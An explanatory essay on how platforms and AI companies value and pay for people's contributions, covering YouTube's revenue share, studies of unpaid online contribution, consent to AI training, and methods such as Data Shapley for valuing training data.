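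It can do this partly because a recorded video does not have to reach viewers within seconds, and YouTube needs to convert it only once. Google also owns much of the equipment. But YouTube has a storage bill that Twitch mostly avoids. Twitch deletes recordings after 7 to 60 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon Web Services Infrastructure Inefficiencies Cause Cuts To Twitch*, whereas YouTube normally keeps a video until somebody removes it.

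### Popular videos pay for unpopular ones

Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos, and each costs $1 a year to convert, check and store. Twenty popular videos bring in a total of $4,000 in advertising revenue, and the other 980 bring in nothing. The platform pays the creators of the popular videos 55%, or $2,200, and keeps $1,800. It spends $980 of that on the videos that earn no money.

If the twenty popular creators moved to a service that accepted nobody else, the service could save the $980 and pay it to them, which would raise their share from 55% to almost 80%. In this sense popular creators subsidise everyone else, and part of the platform's cut pays for letting anyone upload anything.

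Popular creators benefit from supporting small channels, because many of them started with tiny channels that other people's advertising supported. Mohan cites Alan Chikin Chow, who began by making Shorts and now has a 10,000-square-foot studio in Los Angeles. Nobody knows in advance which videos will be popular, so a selective service would have to pay people to choose its creators and would sometimes reject future stars. It would also lose viewers looking for a repair video that only a few hundred people will ever need.

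The subsidy may be smaller than defenders imply, though, because YouTube keeps all the money from ads on channels outside the Partner Program. If the 980 unpopular videos earned an average of $1 each this way, they would cover their own costs. YouTube does not publish its earnings from these channels, which would help show whether it loses or makes money on small creators.

### How much is left over

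If YouTube's costs justify its share, it should have little profit left after paying them. MoffettNathanson estimated YouTube's operating profit for 2024 at $7.8 billion, or 14% of revenue, and projected $10.2 billion, or 16%, for 2025. Alphabet's Google Services division, which includes YouTube and the search engine, had a margin of about 40% in both years.

If the 2024 payout was $25 billion, the four-year average, then of every $100 that YouTube took in, about $46 went to creators and other rights holders, $14 was profit, and the remaining $40 covered everything else. That is a lot to spend on running a website, even one as large as YouTube, but part of it may have paid for YouTube TV's channels.

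Raising creators' share of all 2024 ad revenue from 55% to 70% would have cost YouTube $5.4 billion, about 70% of its estimated $7.8 billion profit. Giving up all of that profit would have raised the share to about 77%. Both calculations assume that every ad ran on a partner's long video, so they overstate the cost of a higher rate for partners alone. YouTube could afford to pay creators more, but far less than creators and their supporters sometimes suggest.

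YouTube's profit margin on advertising is probably higher than 14%, because Alphabet says that margins on subscriptions, platforms and devices are generally lower than on advertising. If YouTube made no profit on its other revenue in 2024, its entire $7.8 billion profit came from ads, a margin of about 22%. On a long video, then, 14 to 22 percentage points of YouTube's 45% share would be profit, and the other 23 to 31 points, between half and two-thirds of its share, would cover costs.

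This calculation is only as reliable as MoffettNathanson's estimate, and the firm has asked Alphabet for "greater disclosure". YouTube shares data centres, engineers and an advertising sales force with the rest of Google, and there is no single correct way to divide these shared costs. Moving $4 billion of them from YouTube to the search business would raise YouTube's profit by half without changing how either business operates. A company also needs some profit to repay its investors, so even perfect accounts would not settle how much of the 14 or 22 points is excessive.

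### What other services charge

Creators often compare YouTube's cut with the much lower fees of services such as Patreon, where fans pay a creator a monthly subscription, and Substack, which publishes paid newsletters. Spotify's service is more like YouTube's, because it distributes other people's recordings to a large audience and recommends what to hear next.

| Service | What it keeps | What it provides |
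|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads | 45% on long videos | Video hosting, recommendations, ad sales |
| YouTube channel memberships | 30% | Video hosting, recommendations, billing |
| Twitch subscriptions | 50%, or 30% for some streamers | Live video, chat, billing |
| Spotify music | About a third | Audio hosting, recommendations, billing, ad sales |
| Patreon | 10% for creators who joined since August 2025 | Membership pages, billing, some hosting |
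| Substack | 10% of paid subscriptions | Newsletter publishing, billing, some recommendations |

Patreon and Substack also pass on card-processing fees. They can charge less because creators usually bring fans from elsewhere, often YouTube, sending a newsletter costs very little compared with streaming video, and neither service has to sell advertising on a creator's behalf. The two-thirds that Spotify pays out goes to record labels, publishers and other rights holders, and a musician with a label may see only a small part of it.

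YouTube's rates for ads and memberships make a better comparison, since the hosting is the same for both. Selling ads takes more work than charging a fan's card, which may explain why YouTube keeps a larger share of ad revenue. But YouTube may also charge less for memberships because it has more competition there. A creator who dislikes the membership rate can send fans to Patreon, but can't as easily take YouTube's advertisers elsewhere. Memberships are still a small business, and creators have received just over $1.5 billion from them in five years, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube news viewing passed 35 billion hours in 2025*.

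Kick, a Twitch rival whose owners are in the online casino business, took the smallest cut. It let streamers keep 95% of subscription revenue, as Fortune (2023) reported, and signed the streamer Félix Lengyel, known as xQc, for up to $100 million over two years. A 5% cut could hardly cover the cost of live video at prices close to Clancy's. Kick had money from elsewhere and wanted to attract streamers quickly, so its rate doesn't show what a platform can afford permanently. Still, competition from Kick may have been one reason Twitch later dropped its plan to cut its top streamers' share after their first $100,000.

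### Why a large cut proves little by itself

YouTube has to attract viewers, advertisers and creators at the same time. Mohan calls this a "flywheel" in which creators bring viewers, viewers bring revenue, and revenue brings more creators. Economists call a business that serves two groups that depend on each other a two-sided market, or a multi-sided market if there are more than two.

Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), showed that it matters how a platform divides its charges between the groups it serves, as well as how much it charges in total. A credit card company may charge shops a fee and give shoppers a reward for using the card, because shops will not accept a card that nobody carries. Neither the fee nor the reward reflects the cost of serving the group it applies to.

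The same reasoning explains why YouTube lets people watch for free. Suppose a creator has 1,000 viewers, each worth 10 cents to advertisers, and streaming the video costs 2.5 cents per viewer. The platform takes in $100 and spends $25 on streaming, which leaves $75 before paying the creator. If it charged viewers 2.5 cents each and 40% of them left, the fees would cover the $15 cost of streaming to the rest, but the platform would have only $60 from advertisers. The creator, on 55% of ad revenue, would earn $33 instead of $55.

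So the creator is better off when viewers pay nothing, but the platform then has to pay the $25 out of its share. If hosting, moderation and ad sales cost another $20, the platform spends all of the $45 it keeps from the $100 and makes no profit. A more efficient platform that spends $10 on streaming and $10 on everything else would also keep $45, but $25 of that would be profit. A creator who knows only that a platform takes 45% cannot tell how much of it is profit.

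Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) shows that when a platform has no competitors, its most profitable price for a member of one group is the cost of serving that person, minus the benefit they bring to the other groups, plus a markup that depends on the platform's market power. For a popular creator, the benefit is large enough to make the price negative, so the platform pays the creator. Market power reduces this payment. To measure the markup, we would need to know the cost and the benefit separately, and we can't work out either from the percentage the platform keeps.

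A low profit would not prove that a platform lacks market power either. The platform could underpay creators and spend the savings on expansion, such as buying the rights to show American football, or it could run its business wastefully. Whether creators could get a better offer elsewhere is more direct evidence of market power.

### Can creators leave?

Armstrong also studied what happens when one group uses a single platform and the other uses several. He called the result a "competitive bottleneck". If some viewers watch only YouTube, a creator who wants to reach them has to post there, even if they also post on TikTok. Platforms then compete hard for the viewers and have less need to offer creators good terms.

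YouTube accounted for a record 15.8% of the time Americans spent watching television in August 2026, Rijo reported. Its advertising revenue in 2025 exceeded the combined $37.8 billion of Disney, NBCUniversal, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Entrepreneur's *YouTube Makes More Ad Revenue Than NBCU, Disney, Paramount and WBD*.

A creator who leaves cannot take this audience along. Substack lets writers download their subscribers' email addresses and write to them from another service. YouTube provides no such list, so a creator with a million subscribers has to persuade each of them to follow. Mohan presents the fact that creators stay as a sign of loyalty. Creators tell him that YouTube is their "home base", and MrBeast, its most popular creator, has "YouTube first" as a rule of success. We would expect creators to say such things whether they stay because the terms are good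 or because their audience is there.

Most creators have no say in the terms. According to Southern (2026), in *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules*, the stricter Shorts rules that YouTube announced in August 2026 apply to existing partners, who also face activity checks on their channels and a deadline for accepting the new terms. Creators who object can refuse, but they lose the income.

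Evidence from the same month suggests that a few creators are in a much stronger position. Netflix had been paying YouTube stars to release their videos on both services at the same time. *YouTube's biggest move yet to defend its turf* (Shaw, 2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that YouTube responded by offering popular channels millions of dollars to keep their videos exclusive for a period. YouTube had also discussed financing some programmes directly and giving creators part of its large deals with brands. It was close to several agreements but had not yet completed any.

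*Creatorverse* (Cobb, 2026) cites a report by the newsletter The Ankler that YouTube had approached at least 15 creators with offers ranging from the low seven figures to $10 million. The offers came with a threat that creators who signed with Netflix would be less likely to appear in YouTube's marketing and would lose their share of some major brand campaigns.

These creators were getting less than YouTube was willing to pay to keep them exclusive, which shows that a real alternative raises pay. YouTube had earlier offered money to creators who turned down a startup called Vessel. YouTube's willingness to pay more does not prove that 55% was too low for ordinary, non-exclusive videos, since a platform would normally have to pay extra for exclusivity.

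In the monopsony example, the platform would not pay one new creator $11 because it would then have to raise everyone else's pay too. Private deals avoid that problem by letting a platform pay more only to the few creators who might leave, which is cheaper. Fifteen offers of $10 million would cost YouTube $150 million at most. Raising creators' share of all its advertising revenue by one percentage point would have cost about $400 million in 2025, and the cost would recur every year. But Shaw notes that funding individual channels could annoy the thousands that get nothing.

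*Netflix vs. YouTube* (Cobb, 2026) describes the idea of a full-scale bidding war between the two companies as an oversimplification, because many creators want to build their own businesses rather than make programmes for a studio. Netflix also asks for videos days in advance and has told some creators to remove their sponsors' messages. Few of the creators who sign with it stop posting on YouTube.

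Netflix is not an alternative for a channel like Carla Lalli Music's. Oakes argues that individual creators have no leverage and should bargain as a group, with stars such as MrBeast leading a campaign for a higher rate. But stars who can each get several million dollars in private talks have less reason to join such a campaign.

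## If people contribute willingly without pay, are they wronged?

Most people who post online never bargain with a platform or ask it for money. Someone who answers a stranger's question about a broken boiler may just enjoy being useful. Others want to build a reputation among fellow enthusiasts, find an audience for their band, or help a cause, as many Wikipedia editors do. Nobody forces them to contribute, they know they won't be paid, and they get to use the site for free.

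Defenders of unpaid contribution conclude that people who contribute willingly are not wronged. The argument depends on two assumptions, that contributors benefit from taking part and that they agreed to what happened to their work. Economists have tested the first assumption by offering people money to stop using online services.

### What a free service is worth to its users

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it. When the service is free, the surplus is its entire value, and economists have no price to help measure it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered people different sums to go without a service for a fixed period. More people accept as the offer rises, and the sum that half would accept is the median value. The median for a month without Facebook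 was about $48. The Facebook offers were real, and participants received the money only if they stayed off the site.

People put a much higher value on some other services. *How much are search engines worth to you?* (Church, 2019) reports medians from the same research of $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. About 80,000 people took part, and some of the offers were hypothetical. All these sums are what people would accept to give something up, which is usually more than they would pay to get it, and few households could pay $17,530 a year for search.

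Some of the same economists have since estimated the value of AI chatbots, which many contributors use and some have unknowingly helped to train. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), they asked about 2,000 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month, offering each person one of seven sums between $1 and $500. The average value was $124.50 a month, or a surplus of $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. The companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was only about $14 billion in 2025.

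But the median user would have given up chatbots for about $11, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. Some people value the tools very highly, which raises the average, and they are not necessarily the people whose writing trained the models. Supporters of treating data as labor make the same objection to free social media.

Counting the whole $48 as something Facebook gives its users is also a problem, because people go there largely to see what their friends have posted. To that extent, contributors are rewarding one another, and Facebook provides the software and servers that connect them. Those may be worth a lot, but we can't tell from the total surplus how much credit should go to Facebook and how much to contributors.

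### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

Someone who leaves Facebook for a month loses touch with friends who still use it. Part of the $48 may therefore compensate for being left out, a loss that would largely disappear if everyone left together.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would want to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Next, they asked how much the student would want if all the other participants at their university deactivated too. Finally, they asked whether the student would like everyone in the study, including themselves, to lose access, and how much they would pay for that or want in return for accepting it. The researchers promised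 to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, so the answers could have real consequences.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists, updates the figures for TikTok. Users valued four weeks of access at an average of $55 when others stayed and $39 when others left too, but they would have paid an average of $24 to switch the app off for everyone on campus. In the 2023 results, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

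The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the students just disliked big technology companies or wanted everyone to spend less time on their phones. Students placed a large positive value on keeping the map apps. TikTok and Instagram users who wished those apps would vanish most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

So people can use a platform every day, demand money to leave it, and still be worse off than if nobody had it. This seriously weakens the argument that willing use proves benefit. But the sample was limited to college students, who live among their friends and may feel left out more easily than older people. The campus shutdown would also last only a month.

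The experiment is a poor argument for paying users. If TikTok harms students by making those who stay away worse off, paying people to post would draw in more of their friends. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest taxes, restrictions, and rules against design features that penalise non-users. Their finding also has little bearing on Wikipedia or a programming forum, because hardly anyone contributes to these for fear of what their friends will say if they don't.

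### A bet about unpaid work

The writer Nicholas Carr and the law professor Yochai Benkler made a well-known bet on whether people would go on contributing without pay. In July 2006 the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis was offering to pay the people who found and shared interesting links on sites such as Digg. In *Calacanis’s wallet and the Web 2.0 dream*, Carr (2006) took this as an early sign that a market for the most talented contributors was forming.

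Benkler disagreed, in a comment that Carr (2006) reprinted in *Benkler on Calacanis’s wallet*. He proposed that in two years judges look at the most influential sites in a category and decide whether they ran on unpaid collaboration or on payment. He expected unpaid collaboration to win. The two men later moved the date to August 2011.

Benkler argued that money changes what taking part means, turning some people into "professionals" and the rest into "suckers". A leading Digg contributor enjoys being an important member of a community. Once Calacanis offers $1,000 a month for the same activity, that person seems to have been working for nothing, and anyone who accepts becomes a badly paid employee. Benkler allowed that paid and unpaid people could work side by side, as they did in open-source software, but he thought this was hard to arrange.

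By 2012, Carr and Benkler each thought the evidence supported him. In *Pay up, Yochai Benkler* (Carr, 2012), Carr pointed out that companies with paid staff now ran most of the popular blogs, and that television networks, film studios and record labels made the most popular videos on YouTube. He conceded that Benkler was right about photography and Wikipedia. Benkler (2012), in *Carr-Benkler wager revisited*, replied that the web now centred on social media, where people take part mainly to express themselves to each other. They never appointed the judges they had planned, and Carr reported winning no money.

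Carr has since looked right about popular video, given that YouTube paid out over $100 billion in four years, and Benkler about Reddit and Wikipedia, which still depend mostly on unpaid contributors. But their bet was about whether contributors would be paid, not who would profit if they weren't. A reader raised this problem in a 2006 comment on Carr's post, writing that Digg was a business its owners could sell at any time, and that the contributors would then be "suckers" even if nobody had ever offered them a salary.

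### What happens when contributors get paid

The Chinese website Sina provided a good test of how money affects bloggers. After hosting blogs without ads for two years, it announced in September 2007 that bloggers could carry ads and keep half the revenue. In *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, Sun and Zhu (2013) used 4.4 million posts to compare 4,200 bloggers who joined the scheme with 26,974 who did not. They counted a post as popular if it had one of the 150 tags that attracted the most readers that month.

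Before the announcement, 28% of the average future participant's posts were popular, compared with 12% for other bloggers. After the scheme opened to everyone, participants' share rose to 41%, while other bloggers' share hardly changed. About half of the increase came from posts about the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive subjects. Participants also posted more often, and their posts improved on the study's measures of quality, including length, pictures and how often readers bookmarked them.

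Bloggers chose whether to join, so those who joined might have been moving towards popular subjects anyway. Sun and Zhu tried to correct for this by using how long and how often each person had blogged, which affected their chances of qualifying. This works only if experience has no other effect on a blogger's choice of subjects, which is debatable. Still, the corrected estimate was also about 13 percentage points, and they found no sign that bloggers knew about the scheme in advance.

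The payments were tiny. Bloggers initially earned 4.5 yuan, or about 69 US cents, for every thousand times an ad appeared. Assuming one ad per page view, a blog with 700 page views a week, the minimum for joining, would have taken about 32 weeks to earn the 100 yuan Sina required before paying out. The effects were strongest for moderately popular blogs. The most popular bloggers were already writing about popular subjects, so they had less to change.

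Volunteers can respond to rewards that have no cash value. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) ran an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, which was struggling to keep new editors. Each month for eleven months, she screened out vandals and advertisers from the newcomers, then picked 150 of the remaining editors at random. She gave them a digital badge, the "Edelweiss with Star", on their personal discussion pages and included their pseudonyms in a public list of winners.

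In the following month, 42% of the winners were active, compared with 35% of the editors without the badge, a difference of roughly 110 people among about 1,600 winners. The difference was smaller for work on the articles themselves, 36% against 32%. Winners remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. Most editors use pseudonyms, so the badge was of no use to their careers. The experiment shows that recognition works, but not that it works better than money, because no group received cash.

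Gallus had reason to avoid cash. She cites research by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini suggesting that small payments to volunteers are often worse than none. In one of their experiments, teenagers collecting for charity raised less when they received 1% of the donations than when they received nothing.

Sina's payments were small too, yet bloggers wrote more. One likely reason is that they had to apply, so people who disliked the idea of blogging for money could ignore the offer. Those who stayed out posted slightly less over time. Benkler might say they had begun to feel like suckers, but they may also have grown bored with blogging, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

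Even when payment increases effort, readers may not benefit. In *Knowledge Market Design* (2010), Yan Chen, Teck-Hua Ho and Yong-Mi Kim tested this on Google Answers, where people paid for answers to their questions. Higher prices brought longer answers but not better ones. Answerers with better reputations did give better answers.

These results suggest that revenue sharing suits people who already want a large audience, because the posts that attract readers also earn the money. It would suit Wikipedia badly, because paying editors by readership would reward adding another paragraph about a film star over writing a new article on a medieval bridge. Small payments might also drive away people who edit because they believe in the project.

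### How much could each person get?

Platforms could avoid trivial payments if they had enough money to pay everyone well. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $201 billion and a profit of $60.5 billion for 2025. In December, an average of 3.58 billion people a day used at least one of its apps. Reddit reported revenue of $2.2 billion, including fees from AI companies for using its posts, and a profit of $530 million. It had about 121 million daily users at the end of the year.

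Most of these people read far more than they write. By an old rule of thumb, about 1% of an online community's members write most of what the others see. The table shows what each person would get if the companies split everything they earned in 2025 among all daily users, or only among that 1%.

| Amount per person for the year | Meta | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue, shared among all daily users | $56 | $18 |
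| All profit, shared among all daily users | $17 | $4 |
| All revenue, shared among the top 1% | $5,600 | $1,800 |
| All profit, shared among the top 1% | $1,700 | $440 |

No company could pay out the revenue figures in practice, because it would have no money left to run its servers. The profit figures are more realistic but would leave nothing for investors. (Without a one-off tax charge of about $16 billion, Meta's 2025 profit would have been $21 per daily user.) Sharing the money with people who visit less than once a day would make every figure smaller. Advertisers also pay much more to reach Americans than to reach most other people, so payments based on what each user brings in would be higher in the United States and lower in most of the world.

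Very little money is at stake for an ordinary user. The median American in the 2019 study wanted $48 to give up Facebook for a month, almost as much as Meta takes in from the average user across all its apps in a year. A payment as small as $4 a year from Reddit might put volunteers off.

The most active contributors have a better case, since many of them would notice an extra $440 a year. But if they spent an hour a day on Reddit, that would be about $1.20 an hour, and even sharing out all of Reddit's revenue would pay them only $5 an hour. An equal split is also unlikely. If payments followed views, as they do on YouTube, a few people would get most of the money and the rest of the 1% would get much less than these averages.

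### Does consent cover a use nobody foresaw?

The other half of the defence is that contributors agreed. Suppose a programmer answers hundreds of questions on a forum in 2012 because strangers once helped her. Ten years later, an AI company copies the answers, trains a model on them and sells access to it for $20 a month. She agreed to let anyone read her answers for free, but she had no idea a product like this would exist. The forum's terms of service may settle whether the company acted legally, but she could still have a moral complaint.

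A defender of the company would say that she gave her answers to everyone and put no limit on what people did with them. If a reader had used one to fix a program that then made him a million dollars, she would have no claim to the money, even though she had not foreseen the profit. The model also helps people who are stuck on a programming problem, as she wanted to do.

That comparison works well for a single answer but less well for a whole archive, especially if people take their questions to the model and stop visiting the forum. Someone who gives books to a library has no complaint when a reader profits from one, but might object if the library closed and sold its books to a dealer. Copying an answer doesn't remove it from the forum, so the programmer's objection is strongest if the forum declines.

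One way to judge what a contributor's consent covers is to ask whether she would still have posted if she had known how her work would be used. Many people who answer questions on forums probably would have, because the answer took ten minutes and reached the person who needed it. But an illustrator who put her portfolio online to attract clients would probably have kept it offline if she had known that a company would train an image generator on it and sell cheap imitations to the same clients. It is hard to argue that she agreed to this by letting people look at her pictures.

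However, people are not very good at guessing what they would have done, and someone angry with AI companies has a reason to say she would have refused. Agreement also doesn't guarantee fair terms. A driver stuck in a snowstorm may gladly pay a passing tow truck ten times the normal price and still have good reason to resent the price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called such deals mutually advantageous exploitation, because both sides agree and both gain, but one takes an unfair share. If he is right, the company may owe something even to a programmer who would have posted anyway. The amount depends on the standard of fair pay we choose, rather than on her consent.

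Wikipedia's licence explicitly lets companies make money from the text, so an editor who chose to publish under it has little ground for objecting to commercial use as such. A free licence is meant to allow new uses without anyone having to ask permission for each one, including uses that few editors in 2005 can have imagined, such as training a chatbot. An editor can still object if a company ignores the licence's conditions.

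Anyone who posts publicly today can know that AI companies may copy the post, so continuing to post looks more like consent than it did in 2012. But it is weak evidence of approval from people who feel they cannot leave, like the students who would have paid to have TikTok switched off. The programmer can stop posting and delete her old answers, but that will not remove what a model has already learned from them.

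The right remedy also depends on the complaint. The illustrator would have refused, so she lost the chance to say no, and a cheque for a few dollars would not give it back. Payment could settle the complaint of a Reddit user who is happy for companies to use the posts but thinks they keep too much of the money. The programmer may not want money at all. She might ask only that the model send people back to the forum, so that others can still get help there.

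## How much is people's work worth to an AI model?

One way to value the writing used to train an AI model is to estimate its replacement cost (what it would cost to hire people to write it from scratch). *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) does this for 64 models from 2016 to 2024. All are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

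### The cost of writing it all again

The estimate depends on a writing speed and a wage. Kandpal and Raffel assume 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but very fast for writing, because it leaves no time to think, check facts or revise. They point out that their own paper would have taken about two hours at this speed, and note in a footnote that it "took considerably longer." The wage is $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries.

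Someone who writes 30 words a minute produces 1,800 an hour, so at $3.85 an hour each word costs about $0.0021. A 2,000-word blog post comes to $4, a 70,000-word novel to $150, and a trillion words to $2.1 billion.

For the cost of training, they used earlier estimates that add up computer hardware, electricity and, for some models, developers' salaries. Their main result is that the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it was 300 times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is far outside the range at 6,000 times, partly because DeepSeek trained it so cheaply. The ratio can rise when a company uses its chips more efficiently, even if no more work has gone into writing the data.

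Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method prices the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, about 374 times as much, which they round to 400. That edition came out in 1974, when a dollar bought several times what it buys now, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

Applied to Wikipedia, the same method gives very different results depending on the assumed cost per word. The English edition had about 7 million articles and over 5 billion words in December 2025, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). At $0.0021 a word, writing it again would cost about $10.7 million, or roughly $1.50 an article. At Britannica's actual cost of 80 cents a word, it would cost $4 billion, or about $570 an article. More than 15 million registered users have edited it,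 so an equal split would give each of them either 71 cents or $267. Neither figure includes the hours editors spent on text that was later deleted.

### Would anyone pay that much?

Kandpal and Raffel conclude that paying the people who wrote the training data should be the most expensive part of making a model. Their estimate is good evidence of how much human work went into the data. But a company would pay $4 for a blog post only if the post made its model at least $4 more valuable, and nobody would commission most of what is on the web. For example, an airport hotel may have 500 reviews, and a company that had to commission its own training data would not pay for the last 490.

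A company that had to pay by the word would also buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training a model on the same text four times did little harm to its performance. The company could therefore buy 250 billion words instead of a trillion and use each four times, which would cut the bill from $2.1 billion to about $530 million.

Another problem is that the estimate includes the full cost of the data for every model, although many models train on the same web pages. Unlike an hour of computing time, a page can be reused. If 30 models shared the cost of one dataset, GPT-4's ratio would fall from 300 to 10. Even then, the data would still cost ten times as much as the training.

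Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the data with AI developers' annual revenue. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of ten companies, and exceeded total revenue for three of them. They suggest royalties as an alternative to paying up front. A company facing a bill larger than its revenue would have trained a smaller model, or none, so we can't infer from the bill what the company would have paid in a real market.

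Replacement cost can also understate what work is worth. It prices a ten-minute answer at 64 cents, even if that answer saves thousands of people an afternoon each.

### All the pages and one page

In September 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Verge that creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content" for AI training. If they objected, he said, Meta could leave their work out and lose very little. Meta's lawyers made a similar argument when a group of authors sued the company for training on pirated copies of their books. In its reply brief, Meta (2025) called any individual book's contribution to a model's performance "infinitesimally small and negligible".

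That can be true of each book taken separately but false of all the books together. Suppose a model trained on a million pages earns nothing, and each tenfold increase in pages adds $2.5 billion to its yearly earnings. With 10 billion pages, it would earn $10 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the pattern of shrinking gains is realistic.

| Pages the company loses | What the model then earns | Loss |
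|---|---|---|
| One | Almost exactly $10 billion | 11 cents |
| Half of them | $9.25 billion | $750 million |
| Nine in ten | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| All of them | Nothing | $10 billion |

Each page is worth 11 cents by its marginal contribution. Paying that for all 10 billion pages would cost $1.1 billion and leave the company with $8.9 billion before the costs of computers and staff. Yet the company earns an average of a dollar per page, and it would have no product without the pages.

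The Shapley value pays each party its average contribution over every order of joining. Under this rule, the fair payment for the same page can vary ninefold depending on which parties we count. If the pages are the only parties, they split the $10 billion equally and each gets $1. If the company is a party too, and the pages earn nothing from AI without it, each page gets 11 cents again. This is because early pages add the most, but a page that joins early has probably joined before the company, in which case it adds nothing. If a second company could build an equally good model from the same pages, each page's share would rise to about 16 cents.

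Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, responded to Zuckerberg in *Is Zuckerberg right*. He agrees about one creator's work, but points out that Zuckerberg assumes creators will never organise. If everyone withdrew their work, training would more or less stop.

The table suggests that organising would be harder than this implies. A boycott that withholds half of all pages costs the company only 7.5% of its earnings, because the remaining pages contain much of the same information. A smaller group might do better if it controlled nearly everything written on a subject, as the publishers of a medical speciality's journals might.

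A work's marginal contribution also depends on what the company already has, however it got it. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by authors suing Meta, gives an example. Meta's engineers compared a publisher's catalogue with LibGen, a pirate library that Meta had downloaded. One engineer testified that Meta didn't need to go ahead with the publisher because 90% of its catalogue was already in LibGen. The books had lost most of their marginal value to Meta because Meta had copied them without paying. A rule that paid authors only for their marginal contribution would reward a company for this kind of copying.

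### Measuring a contribution

The simplest way to measure what somebody's work adds to a model is a leave-one-out test. The company trains the model twice, once with the work and once without it, and compares the results. This requires an extra training run for every contributor. Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the data, so two models trained on identical text differ slightly. For a single blog post, that difference would be much larger than the effect of leaving the post out.

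Developers do use such tests for bigger decisions, such as whether to include a source or filter it differently, but with much smaller models to keep the cost down. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), reports training models of 1.2 billion parameters with and without a proposed change to the data. But a source that helps a small model may add less to a large one that has learned the same things from other data.

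Leave-one-out tests also fail when sources overlap. If two websites carry the same recipe, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though deleting both would lose the recipe.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a measure called Data Shapley to deal with this. It divides the model's score on a test among the pieces of training data, as partners in a joint venture divide earnings. The two recipe sites would share the credit. An exact calculation would mean training a separate model on every possible combination of the data, which is impossible in practice even for 1,000 records.

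Ghorbani and Zou's shortcut adds the records one at a time in random order, retraining the model and measuring how much each record improves it. Once the model scores almost as well as one trained on the full dataset, the program stops and gives the remaining records a value of zero for that round. It repeats this with new random orders and averages each record's values.

Ghorbani and Zou tried Data Shapley on British health records, using 1,000 patients to predict each of two kinds of cancer. Predictions got worse when they removed the most valuable records first, as expected, and improved when they removed the least valuable ones. In a larger test with records from 22 health centres, Nottingham's had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They thought this might be because age predicted the disease well in the data as a whole but not among the Nottingham patients. A scheme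 that paid by Data Shapley would give those patients nothing, or even charge them, though they had done nothing wrong.

Ghorbani and Zou also stress that data has no universal value, because a record's score depends on the learning method, the test and the rest of the data. If an AI company tested its model on medical questions one year and on poetry the next, every author's pay would change. Even so, Data Shapley is increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024).

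*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a royalty scheme. When a model produces a text or picture, the scheme compares how likely the same output would be from models trained on different combinations of copyright owners' work.

Suppose a model trained only on public-domain text would produce a certain sentence one time in 10,000. Adding a magazine's archive raises this to one in 1,000, adding a newspaper's raises it to one in 100, and adding both also gives one in 100. The scheme uses logarithms, so we can count each tenfold increase as one point. The newspaper adds two points if it is added first and one if it is added second, an average of 1.5. The magazine adds one point if it is added first and none if it is added second, an average of 0.5. The newspaper therefore gets 75% of the royalty and the magazine 25%,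 whereas a leave-one-out test would give the magazine nothing.

In tests with four famous painters, the scheme gave the largest share to the painter whose style the picture most resembled. When the picture had nothing to do with any of them, the four still got nearly equal shares, because the shares always add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scheme avoids lopsided payments, but it also means that a company would pay owners for pictures their work had not influenced, unless it kept that money back.

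The scheme is also hard to extend beyond a few owners, because each new owner doubles the number of combinations. Sampling the combinations reduces the computation, and another method estimates Shapley values during a single training run. Still, Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners. They warn that payments for very small sources would be tiny and possibly noisy. The scheme might therefore be practical for paying a few record labels but not millions of bloggers.

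Influence estimates don't require retraining the model. During training, each page slightly changes the model's parameters. If the change from a page about glaciers also makes a particular answer about glaciers more likely, the page gets a high score for that answer. A program can calculate these scores from the finished model, or from copies saved during training. The scores are approximate, and the program has to repeat the calculation for a vast number of pages.

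As of 2026, researchers had not agreed on which of these methods to trust. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines, beats the influence methods in some published comparisons and loses to them in others. The study's own tests use invented facts, which a model can only have learned from the documents that state them, so the correct sources are known.

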